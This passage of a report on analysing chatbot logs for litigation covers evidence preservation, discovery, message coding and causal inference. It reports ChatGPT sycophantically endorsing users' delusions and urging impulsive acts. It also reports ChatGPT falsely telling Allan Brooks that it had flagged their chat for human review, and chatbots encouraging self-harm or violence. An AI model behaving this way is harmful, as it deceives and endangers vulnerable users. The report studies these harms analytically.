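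Soelberg chose what to post, and he probably favoured conversations that supported his beliefs. Collins and colleagues note that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing himself or his mother, but that helps neither side much, because he could have kept such a conversation private. The bank's lawyers also allege that ChatGPT never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. The posted chats can't prove this, since one such suggestion in an unposted chat would disprove it.

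Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, quotes an exchange in which ChatGPT tells him that he notices what others miss and links this to a divine directive. In the same exchange, Soelberg recalls resisting the chatbot's repeated claims that he was a genius. The extract doesn't show whether he remembered correctly. If he did, the earlier conversations may be stronger evidence of influence than the quoted one, because they would show him giving in to an idea he had at first rejected. If he didn't, the idea may have been his own.

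Even the date of the deaths differs between accounts. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* gives 3 August and reports that police found the bodies two days later. Daily Journal, citing the complaints, gives 5 August. An analyst must know when the harm occurred to identify the final reply. In this case, finding a message that Soelberg sent on 4 August would rule out the earlier date.

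The federal order of 13 April 2026 resolved none of this. Judge Richard Seeborg let the Lyons case continue because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle it. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that what caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as what caused Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI's duty to warn could also differ, because it depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about.

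The two estates may therefore need different parts of the same log. The bank will look for everything ChatGPT wrote about Adams, and Lyons will look for everything it wrote about Soelberg's death. An extract that one side prepared for one case could badly mislead an expert in the other.

### What to secure, and what a user can download

ChatGPT users can export their own history, and researchers who collect these exports have described much of what they contain. OpenAI holds most of the data that the exports leave out.

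| What to secure | Why it matters | In the user's own export? |
|---|---|---|
| Every conversation, on every account | The decisive exchange may be one that nobody has quoted | Only conversations the user has not deleted, one account at a time |
| Timestamps | They put replies, acts and outside events in order | Yes, in ChatGPT's original file format |
| Regenerated and edited messages | The user may have read several answers to one question | Yes, as side branches |
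| Stored memory at each date | It formed part of the model's context | Partly, as a series of updates |
| System prompts (the developer's standing instructions) | They can change the replies even if the user has not changed | Probably not in full |
| Exact model version | A fair replay needs the same model | A model name, which may not reflect every update |
| Safety-classifier flags | They record what the company's software detected, and when | Apparently not |
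| Use of other chatbots | Another product may have influenced the user | No |

The chat logs collected for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) came as Word documents, PDFs, web pages and official exports. The official exports also included the model's name and the time of each message, so a family with access to the account should save the original export as well as any screenshots.

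That file stores each conversation as a tree, which gains a branch whenever the user asks for a new answer or edits and resends an earlier message. The researchers kept one branch per conversation, normally the one the file marked as current. This is sensible in a study of many logs, but when investigating a single case, the abandoned branches are evidence too. A user might have requested five answers before one agreed with him. He could have read all five, but ordinarily only the branch he continued would be in the model's context later. The tree can also contain hidden messages, which the user never saw but which may have influenced the visible reply. The researchers left these out, but an expert in a lawsuit should ask for them.

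Analysts can partly reconstruct stored memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) recovered 2,050 memory entries from users' exports by searching for the tool that ChatGPT uses to store, update and delete them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) searched the user's message just before each entry for phrases such as "remember this", to see whether the user had asked ChatGPT to save it. An analyst could apply the entries in date order to estimate what the memory contained on a particular night.

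The estimate will be incomplete if the user deleted a conversation in which an update occurred. It may also omit passages that the software retrieved from old conversations without saving a note. Without this material, an analyst could attribute a reply to the user's last message when the reply depended on something from months earlier, and a replay would start from the wrong context.

Safety flags are mainly evidence of what the company knew. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the Raines' lawyers' allegation that OpenAI documented the themes of Adam's conversations and could have flagged messages for human review. A flag is weaker evidence of how a reply affected the user, although a series of flags might help date a change in the user's condition.

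Gaps in a log are easy to misread. Suppose a user writes every night until March, stops for three weeks and returns on the night of the harm. He may have been feeling better, or he may have switched to another company's chatbot, which could have calmed him or made him worse. An analyst should check his phone, app purchases and browser history before concluding that he used no chatbot during the gap.

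A second account can also leave the record incomplete. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI has said that it banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 and that she then set up another account, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The record of the banned account alone would have ended about eight months before the attack.

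### Retired models as lost evidence

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, within days of the deaths of Adams and Soelberg. Collins and colleagues report that users complained about the change and that Altman promised to restore some of the old personality. A relative who repeated Soelberg's questions to ChatGPT a week after the deaths could have received quite different answers, and would have learned little about the ones he received.

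When a company withdraws a model from public use, it may still keep the model's weights, the fixed internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A plaintiff should ask the company to preserve those weights, along with the system prompts for each date, the memory software, the safety classifiers and the settings that control word selection. The model's name alone may not be enough to identify the system that produced the replies, because a company can change a model's instructions, as alleged in Raine, without changing its name.

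A court could protect trade secrets by letting an expert run the old model on the company's own computers. If the company has destroyed the weights, a later court order cannot recover them, and an expert will have to use a related model and explain how it may differ.

### Preservation and discovery

The first step is usually a preservation demand, a letter telling a company to keep evidence for an expected lawsuit. It needs to arrive before routine deletion removes that evidence. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI had a 30-day retention policy for temporary chats.

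A copyright suit interrupted that policy. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. Law360's *OpenAI* reports that she also planned a conference on possible motions over spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. On 9 October she ended the general duty to save new logs, but those already saved remained accessible (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*).

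Which chats survive in unrelated cases could depend on the dates of that order. A temporary chat from 11 April 2025, the day Adam Raine died, would have turned 30 days old two days before the order. Soelberg died while the order was in force, so OpenAI may still have chats from his last months that he deleted. His estate would have to persuade a court to let it use data that OpenAI set aside for a different lawsuit.

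Once a suit is under way, each side can demand evidence from the other through discovery. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports that courts are treating AI chats like other electronic records. In the copyright litigation, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT logs. She found them relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case, and considered that removing identifying details and restricting who could see and use the logs under a protective order would reduce the privacy risk. But she refused to make the New York Times produce records of its own AI use, because they were not relevant to the central issue and reviewing more than 80,000 entries would have taken over 1,300 hours.

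In a case about a user's death, that user's log should easily pass both tests. Plaintiffs may have more trouble obtaining other users' logs, which an expert would need to estimate how often similar conversations precede harm. The copyright order offers some precedent, but the law firm Anderson Kill points out that it covered a one per cent sample and excluded temporary and deleted chats. If people tend to delete conversations they are ashamed of, such a sample could miss much of the relevant evidence.

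A stay can also delay access to the record. When the San Francisco Superior Court stayed the coordinated cases, it also barred discovery motions. The parties still had to negotiate in good faith over outstanding requests, but a family could not ask the court to compel an answer.

Some plaintiffs try to get records sooner. In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe, who alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions, applied for a temporary restraining order. The *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026) sought, among other things, to make OpenAI preserve and produce the stalker's complete chat logs and account activity. Governments can also issue subpoenas. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University.

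### Access after a death, and other people's privacy

The federal Stored Communications Act restricts when providers may disclose the contents of users' electronic communications. In Ajemian v. Yahoo (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the Act does not stop a provider from giving a dead person's emails to personal representatives who can lawfully consent. According to veda.ng, a personal website, the ruling allowed Yahoo to disclose the emails but did not require it to. If the Act covers chatbots, Soelberg's estate may be able to consent to disclosure of his chat logs, but his mother's estate probably can't.

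Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. The website veda.ng treats chat logs and saved memories as protected contents. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, however, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found on 3 December 2026 that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, though she did not rule that it never applies.

Judge Corley had to decide whether the public could read Van Rootselaar's logs. OpenAI wanted them all sealed, and its reasons included British Columbia's privacy law and a police investigation. She found a blanket seal unjustified, partly because the press had already published many of the conversations and neither the police nor the province had asked for one. She set the release for 8 December, with narrow redactions, and withheld conversations about weapons and explosives. An expert rarely needs logs to be published so widely, because access under a protective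 order is enough for the analysis.

The General Data Protection Regulation gives European users a right to a copy of their personal data. Participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used this right to obtain their data exports. The regulation does not cover the dead, so a bereaved family has to rely on national law.

Logs also contain private information about other people. A user may have described a parent's illness or a friend's affair, and neither person agreed to let a lawyer read about it. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) treats this as a problem of contextual integrity, meaning that information should move in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used software to replace names, email addresses and phone numbers with fake ones. In a causation case, each person needs the same substitute name throughout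 so that an analyst can follow how the chatbot's account of, say, the user's mother changed over six months.

### What SB 243 requires companies to report

California's companion chatbot law will add little to any individual's record. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. It exempts those used only for purposes like customer service or productivity, so it may well cover a general assistant that people also confide in. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year the number of times they referred users to crisis services and their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include information that identifies users, and the law doesn't require operators to keep conversations.

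An annual total of referrals is hard to interpret. A high number could mean that the software detects distress well, that many users are in distress, or that the software sends the same notice repeatedly to a few people. According to California Legislature staff, an earlier version of the bill would have required two counts that are more useful: how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. With the first count, readers could at least have compared referrals with the detected cases that called for one. That version would also have required regular independent audits.

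The law may still help plaintiffs indirectly. Operators must measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods", although Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify. A company may have records of these measurements, and a family can ask for those about its own relative. People injured by a violation can also sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, but they must show that the violation caused the injury.

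## Coding a log of many thousands of messages

Some logs are too long to read closely from beginning to end. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* had a log of 121,415 messages, which would take more than 330 hours to read at ten seconds a message. Analysts code these logs by defining labels, such as "endorses a delusion", and applying them to single messages, usually with a language model doing most of the labelling. They can then find the passages worth reading and estimate how often the chatbot behaved in a certain way and when it started.

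### Writing the codes

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is the most useful published example. It applies 28 codes, covering sycophancy, delusions, relationships, mental health and harm to oneself or others, to 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, one of whom died by suicide. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a test that measures delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots.

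Each code has a description of what to include and exclude, an example that fits and an example that doesn't. A message counts as suicidal only if it explicitly states a present or future wish or plan, and the example that doesn't fit is a song lyric. The code for delusional thinking excludes fiction, jokes, common religious beliefs and remarks about other people's delusions.

A strictly worded code makes labels more consistent but misses veiled messages. It would probably miss Sewell Setzer's last question, about coming home, because the question contained no explicit statement. An expert could add a code for veiled references but would have to define it from the earlier conversations. An expert who has already read the last night's messages could too easily write a definition to fit them, so both sides should agree on the codes before anyone reads that part of the log.

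### Scoring each message

The researchers gave a language model each message, the three messages before it and the description of one code. The model had to explain whether the code applied, quote the words that supported it, and then give a score from 0 to 10. The quotations are useful in a lawsuit because a person can check them quickly.

The researchers then chose a cutoff for each code, using messages that people had also labelled. Most codes needed a score of 7, but those for self-harm and violence, and a few others, needed a 9. A higher cutoff produces fewer false flags but misses more real instances. When examining a single case, it may be better to set a low cutoff for grave messages, because someone should read all the messages flagged as grave anyway.

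Three earlier messages are not much context. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes an alternative in which a model scores each turn several times, using the whole conversation up to that point. The paper uses this method to detect parasocial relationships, one-sided bonds like a fan's with a celebrity, which are hard to recognize from an isolated message. More context would help with interpreting a phrase like Setzer's "home". But after processing months of despairing messages, a model may also label a neutral sentence as despairing. An analyst could score the log both ways and have people read the messages whose scores differ.

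### Checking the labels against human raters

The researchers tested the labels on 560 messages, taking ten flagged messages and ten random ones for each code. Three people rated each message without knowing how the model had labelled it. The model's label matched the majority rating for 77.9% of the messages.

Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, so the researchers also reported kappa, which corrects for it:

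κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model applied the code to 53% of these messages and the human majority applied it to 34%. At those rates, they would have agreed about 48.9% of the time by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57; the researchers give .566. The human raters' kappa with each other was only slightly higher, at .613, so part of the problem is that the codes are ambiguous.

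The model's errors were mostly false alarms. It missed 8 of the 191 messages that most human raters coded, but most raters rejected 116 of its 299 flags. Among the 280 random messages, the model flagged 49 and most raters flagged 25. If those messages are typical, the model's raw rates average about twice what human raters would find. The researchers recommend using their tool only to compute broad statistics or to select messages for human review.

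Accuracy also varied between codes. Raters confirmed 11 of 12 flags for a chatbot expressing romantic interest, but only 4 of 13 for a chatbot attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. They barely agreed on the second code. The study nevertheless reports that chatbots attributed such significance in 37.5% of their messages, a figure an expert should use cautiously. The error rates are themselves rough because there were only 20 test messages per code.

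The study's best-known result is that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. Its definition of sycophancy is broad and includes restating what the user said, encouragement and emotional reassurance, all of which a good counsellor might offer. The researchers also had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, and they caution that their codes cannot distinguish a delusional log from an ordinary one. A plaintiff's expert who cites the 70% should expect to be asked how often the same chatbot does these things with other users.

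An expert working on a new log needs to measure the errors again, because another user may joke more or write more fiction. For a common behaviour, the expert can have people rate random samples of flagged and unflagged messages, and then correct the total:

estimated true cases = flagged messages × share confirmed + unflagged messages × share missed

If human raters find that 60% of 10,000 flagged messages were flagged correctly and that the model missed 2% of 90,000 unflagged ones, the estimated total is 6,000 + 1,800 = 7,800. The expert should check early and late months separately. Otherwise, a change in the model's error rate, perhaps because the user began a long role-play, could look like drift in the chatbot's behavior. The raters should not know which side hired the expert or how long before the harm each message was sent.

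### The Brooks log

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on it. He gave up the belief after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini chatbot (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then studied the full log of more than a million words.

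Adler labeled the messages automatically, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that the classifiers flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and affirmation of his uniqueness in more than 90%. OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

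These rates support Adler's argument that OpenAI already had tools that could have detected the problem, which is relevant to whether the company took enough care. They are less helpful for attributing the harm, because a label that applies to nearly every message cannot show which messages changed Brooks's mind. Weekly rates would be more informative if ChatGPT had agreed less at the beginning. Scoring how extravagant each endorsement was would also be more informative.

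The Brooks log also shows that some codes require facts from outside the conversation. After Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions, it repeatedly told him that it had flagged their conversation for human review, which it could not do. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, but he found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it was true. A rater who has only the text can't check such a claim. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports poor agreement between the model and the human raters (a kappa of .25) on the code for chatbots that misrepresent their abilities, and this may be part of the reason.

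### Finding rare, grave messages

Users may express suicidal thoughts in only a tiny share of their messages, and when an event is that rare, even an accurate tool produces mostly false flags. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 messages in a log express suicidal thoughts, and a tool correctly flags 90% of these (sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the others (specificity). It would flag 90 messages correctly and 999 incorrectly.

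True flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False flags: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. An expert who reported the raw total would give nearly eleven times the true number of messages. Yet the tool labelled 99% of the log correctly, and a tool that never flagged anything would have labelled about 99.9% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for measuring how well a tool finds rare messages.

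People can solve this by reading every flagged message. At half a minute each, 1,089 messages take about nine hours, which is little time in a case about a death. Two of the researchers read all the user messages that their tool had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). The earlier check of ten flags for violent thoughts had given a rate of 80%, so a small sample can be quite misleading.

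The researchers did not read all the flagged chatbot replies in the same way, although these would matter at least as much in a lawsuit. Their tool flagged 106 replies as encouraging or facilitating self-harm. In a sample of ten, most raters agreed with only three of the flags. One of the rejected flags was for a reply about a future resurrection ritual that did not make clear who would be resurrected. At that rate, about 32 of the 106 flags would be correct, but the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be from about 7 to 69.

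The same uncertainty applies to the study's findings on how chatbots respond in a crisis. After users' suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred users to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. An early draft gave the last figure as 17% in one passage, but the authors' summary of the published conference paper gives 33.3%. A few participants account for most of these cases. Only three of the 19 sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones.

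Reading the flagged messages cannot reveal the suicidal messages that the tool missed, of which there are ten in the invented example. Reading a random sample of unflagged messages does not help much either. By the same 3/n rule as in the trials, if an analyst read 3,000 of them and found no suicidal messages, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or roughly 100 messages across the log. An analyst would do better to lower the cutoff, search for euphemisms the user is known to have used, and read every message from the days around the harm and any earlier crisis.

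### Counts and their denominators

Lawyers often cite counts of messages, which can mislead without the total number of messages. The Raines' lawyers allege that Adam's daily use rose sharply. If 2% of the replies to him were harmful throughout, he would have received a harmful one every day or two at 30 replies a day, and six a day at 300. The daily count would have risen tenfold without any change in how the chatbot behaved. An expert should report both the rate, as evidence about drift, and the count, as evidence about Adam's exposure.

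The number of referrals that OpenAI cites should also be reported as a share of a total, ideally the number of Adam's messages that called for a referral. A hundred referrals in response to 120 such messages would be a much better record than a hundred in response to 1,000. Counting words would be even less informative, because the word "suicide" may appear both in a reply that gives the number of a suicide prevention line and in one that encourages suicide.

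A count over a fixed period is easier to interpret. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a different lawsuit against OpenAI, which describes ChatGPT answering 1,460 messages from a manic user within 48 hours. That is an average of about one message every two minutes, so the user can have had little time to sleep. The count does not show whether ChatGPT caused or prolonged the mania, since manic people may sleep little and write a lot anyway.

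The choice of denominator can also make the same problem look larger or smaller. In October 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI disclosed that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users (0.07%) showed possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* gives the company's other figure, 0.01% of messages. Both could be correct, because most messages from a person in crisis may contain no sign of it.

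OpenAI cautioned that its estimates were uncertain and could change significantly. The rates are so low that a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users would produce about 800,000 false cases, more than the entire estimate.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and calculated rates per conversation. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort the user's beliefs about reality or lead the user to judgments or actions that did not reflect their own values. The most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

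These rates don't show how many people were affected. Suppose that 1,000 people have 100 conversations each, and that 100 of the 100,000 conversations are severe. Those severe conversations could involve 100 different people, a tenth of all users, or they could all involve one person. Privacy restrictions prevented Sharma and colleagues from linking each user's conversations, so their method would miss influence that built up across many mild ones.

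They also analysed conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not determine why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so a company can't infer from a user's approval that a conversation was harmless.

Even with a suitable denominator, an average may describe the heaviest users or the typical user, depending on how it is calculated. Two participants supplied nearly half of the messages in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The researchers kept those two from dominating the result by calculating a rate for each person and averaging the 19 rates. By that method, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9% of their messages. Pooling the messages would have given about 23%, assuming that chatbots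 wrote half of them.

### Why codes that occur together do not show cause

The researchers also examined which codes tended to follow one another. They report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

The 7.4 cannot be a ratio of probabilities. With the pooled rate of 23%, the researchers' method for calculating the baseline gives the chance of at least one romantic chatbot message in any three as

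1 − (1 − 0.23)³ ≈ 54%

The 7.4 is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that the probability increases 7.4 times, which would be impossible starting from 54%. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying odds of 54 to 46 by 7.4 gives nearly 9 to 1, so the probability rises from about 54% to about 90%. The association is still strong, but a juror who heard "7.4 times more likely" would probably imagine a much larger increase.

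The baseline also comes from the whole collection, including conversations without romance. If a user asks the chatbot to play a lover, both sides will send romantic messages throughout the role-play, and the codes will appear together even if no single message prompted the next. An analyst could reduce this problem by comparing stretches of the same conversation, but that would still not establish who was leading whom. Mehta and colleagues tried to estimate this with a statistical model.

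After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was also, on average, more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative point. This comparison can't establish that romance kept people talking. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 remain, while only five remain halfway through a conversation of ten. If romance is more common in long conversations, romantic messages will have more messages after them even if they didn't keep anyone talking. The researchers say that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

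A better test would take conversations that had all reached, say, 200 messages, and compare how often users stopped after a romantic reply with how often they stopped after other replies. Comparing each user only with themselves would also help, because some people write more than others whatever the chatbot says. Even then, a user who was enjoying the conversation might both invite romantic replies and keep writing.

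Users sometimes describe the chatbot's effect on their actions directly. Sharma and colleagues found people who had acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had validated. Others had sent personal messages that it drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". An expert could add codes for messages in which the user reports following the chatbot's advice, rejecting it or making a decision because of it. People can be mistaken about why they did something, but these reports link a particular reply to a particular act. An expert can sometimes check them, for instance by comparing the chatbot's draft with the text message the user sent.

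## Ruling out other causes

A coded log may contain thousands of replies that endorsed a user's despair, but the crisis might have happened without them. People talk to chatbots about illnesses, bereavements and failing relationships, some of which would have got worse anyway. An analyst therefore needs to know what else was happening in the user's life and when it began.

### When getting worse leads to more chatting

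People who are getting worse may talk to chatbots more, so heavy use before a crisis may be a symptom of their decline rather than a cause of it. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause.

Heavy chatbot use can look harmful simply because people chat more when they are getting worse. A hypothetical chatbot has 10,000 users and no effect on any of them. Of these users, 9,000 are stable and have a 1% risk of a crisis in the next month, while 1,000 are getting worse and have a 20% risk. Nobody's risk depends on how much they chat, but the people who are getting worse chat more.

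| Use | Stable users | Users getting worse | Crises | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5,400 | 100 | 54 + 20 = 74 | 1.3% |
| Moderate | 2,700 | 300 | 27 + 60 = 87 | 2.9% |
| Heavy | 900 | 600 | 9 + 120 = 129 | 8.6% |

Heavy users have more than six times the risk of light users, and moderate users fall in between. Epidemiologists call this a dose-response pattern and often treat it as evidence of causation. An expert who put the highest and lowest risks into the formula for the probability of necessity would get 84% for heavy use, even though the true figure is zero.

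The pattern disappears if the analyst compares stable users only with other stable users, but that requires knowing who was stable. If medical records identified only half the people who were getting worse, the analyst would wrongly count the other half as stable. In that supposedly stable group, the risk would still rise from 1.2% with light use to 5.8% with heavy use.

Distressed people seem to use chatbots differently. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared 195 people who had at least moderate symptoms of depression with 571 who had fewer. The more depressed group had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. They were also about twice as likely to seek support in the conversations the researchers checked for it.

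However, the more depressed group did not have more conversations overall, averaging about 238 each compared with about 246 for the others. In this sample, depression was associated with different topics and hours more than with the number of conversations. Sehgal and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT had affected anyone's symptoms, partly because their questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks.

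### Coincidence among 1.2 billion users

In November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), OpenAI's head of consumer products put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. The International Association for Suicide Prevention gives a global suicide rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people for 2021 in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at that rate, and the product had no effect on them, the expected number of deaths would be

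1.2 billion × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 107,000 a year

or about 290 a day. The true figure could be quite different, because ChatGPT's users are not a cross-section of the world's population. But many people will certainly die within days of using ChatGPT by coincidence alone.

A company can take this argument further. If one in a thousand of those people had a log as disturbing as the ones in the lawsuits, there would be about 107 such cases a year even if the replies made no difference to any of them. That is about three times the number of suits in the coordinated California proceeding. Lawyers and reporters find the worst logs, so a collection of terrible logs is weak evidence that the product raises the suicide rate.

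By the same arithmetic, the company also can't use overall suicide rates to show that ChatGPT doesn't cause suicides. If ChatGPT caused 1,000 extra suicides a year, the total among its users would rise by less than 1%. The global rate changed by about that much between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9 per 100,000, so 1,000 extra or prevented deaths could easily go unnoticed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. If those rates still held with 1.2 billion users, they would amount to about 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week, respectively.

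These estimates show that people who already appear to be in danger often use ChatGPT, so for some people a conversation with it will be their last. The estimates are also evidence of what the company knew about the scale of the risk, but they do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or psychotic.

An assessment of one person's case starts from the base rate for people with a similar history, which may be many times the general rate if the user had attempted suicide before. Details of the case can then make coincidence more or less likely. Coincidence is more plausible if the chatbot only helped with homework that evening than if it argued a wavering user out of telling his parents, because that reply could have changed what happened next.

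### Dating what happened outside the chat

The most useful document for separating causes is often a timeline drawn from records kept for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit. Medical records contain the dates of diagnoses, earlier crises and changes in medication. School records can show when absences began or grades fell. Phone records can show when someone stopped calling friends, and sometimes when they began sleeping less.

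An analyst should build this timeline before adding the chats to it. If a user's attendance collapsed in October and their first personal conversation with the chatbot was in December, the chatbot did not cause the collapse. It could still have made the user's problems worse from December onwards. In Raine, OpenAI's defence is that Adam had risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT. This can at most settle how his problems began.

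Records usually give the date when somebody noticed a problem, which may be months after it started. They can also omit the chatbot. Sewell Setzer's therapist made two diagnoses without knowing about Character.AI, so someone reading only the therapist's notes would find an explanation that left out the app. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, says that even when a patient mentions a chatbot, the clinician may not learn what the patient told it.

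Sleep loss is especially hard to place in the sequence of events. Sleeplessness is a symptom of mania and can also trigger it. A user who is awake at 3 a.m. may open the app because he can't sleep, or stay awake because he is using it. Phone data from before his relationship with the chatbot began could show whether he was already staying up that late.

### Who raised an idea and who escalated it

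For each important idea in the log, an analyst can find who mentioned it first, who first endorsed it, and who made it more extreme or more practical. This gives more information than a count of harmful replies. In one log, a user might mention a vague suspicion about a neighbour, and the chatbot might turn it into a conspiracy theory. In another, the user might supply every new detail while the chatbot only agrees.

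The first mention of an idea in a log may not be its origin. The user could have held it for years, or picked it up from a friend or another company's chatbot. Mathias Habib's lawyers allege that ChatGPT led him into dark philosophical conversations unprompted. A reader of the log can tell whether ChatGPT raised the subject first, but not whether Habib had already been thinking about it.

A chatbot is also not always at fault for raising a subject first. It might ask a despairing user whether he is thinking of suicide, as a good counsellor might. If the user raised the subject first, that does not excuse the chatbot, because the user may have been asking for help.

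Mehta and colleagues used a statistical version of this method, based on what economists call Granger causality. One series of events Granger-causes another if the second can be predicted better from the past of both series than from its own past alone. They found that the chatbot's influence on the user overtook the user's influence on the chatbot after about two turns. Granger causality does not prove causation, because something else, such as the onset of mania, could still drive both sides of the conversation.

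The labels in this analysis also record only whether a message endorsed a delusion. A mild delusion and a dangerous one get the same label, so the analysis can show that delusions recurred but not whether they grew more extreme. An analyst working on one case could also rate each message for conviction and severity, although human raters would probably disagree more often about those ratings.

### Change points

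A change point is a date on which a series of measurements shifts to a new level or trend. An analyst might plot the user's messages per day, the share written at night and the share expressing hopelessness, then use software to find the date that best divides each series in two. The chatbot is a less likely cause of a jump in hopelessness if the jump came in the week a relationship ended than if it followed a change in the chatbot's replies.

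Such software will usually report a best date even when the person declined gradually. It also tests many dates, which makes false alarms likely. With 200 possible dates and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an analyst should expect about ten apparent changes in a series that never changed. The software has to correct for this. The analyst should also list the dates of known outside events before looking at the results, because afterward it is too easy to find some event near any date.

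Comparing people before and after they first use a chatbot can mislead, because people choose when to start. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares people's social media posts in the year before and the year after they first mentioned using a companion chatbot. Someone may well turn to such an app, or write about it, during an unusually lonely month. Afterwards, they could get worse because the same troubles continued or better through ordinary recovery.

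### Model updates as natural experiments

A change the company makes is better evidence, because the user did not choose its date. The clearest example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways that OpenAI had not intended. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

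An update that is later reversed is more informative than one that stays in place. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studies programmers using a similar event, the 19 days when Anthropic's Fable 5 model was unavailable to all customers. To bias the results, another cause would have had to affect only Fable 5's users, starting the day the model became unavailable and ending the day it returned.

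If a user's messages became more reckless on 25 April and calmed down on 29 April, few other explanations would fit both dates. The weekend between them might, so the analyst should compare it with the same user's other weekends.

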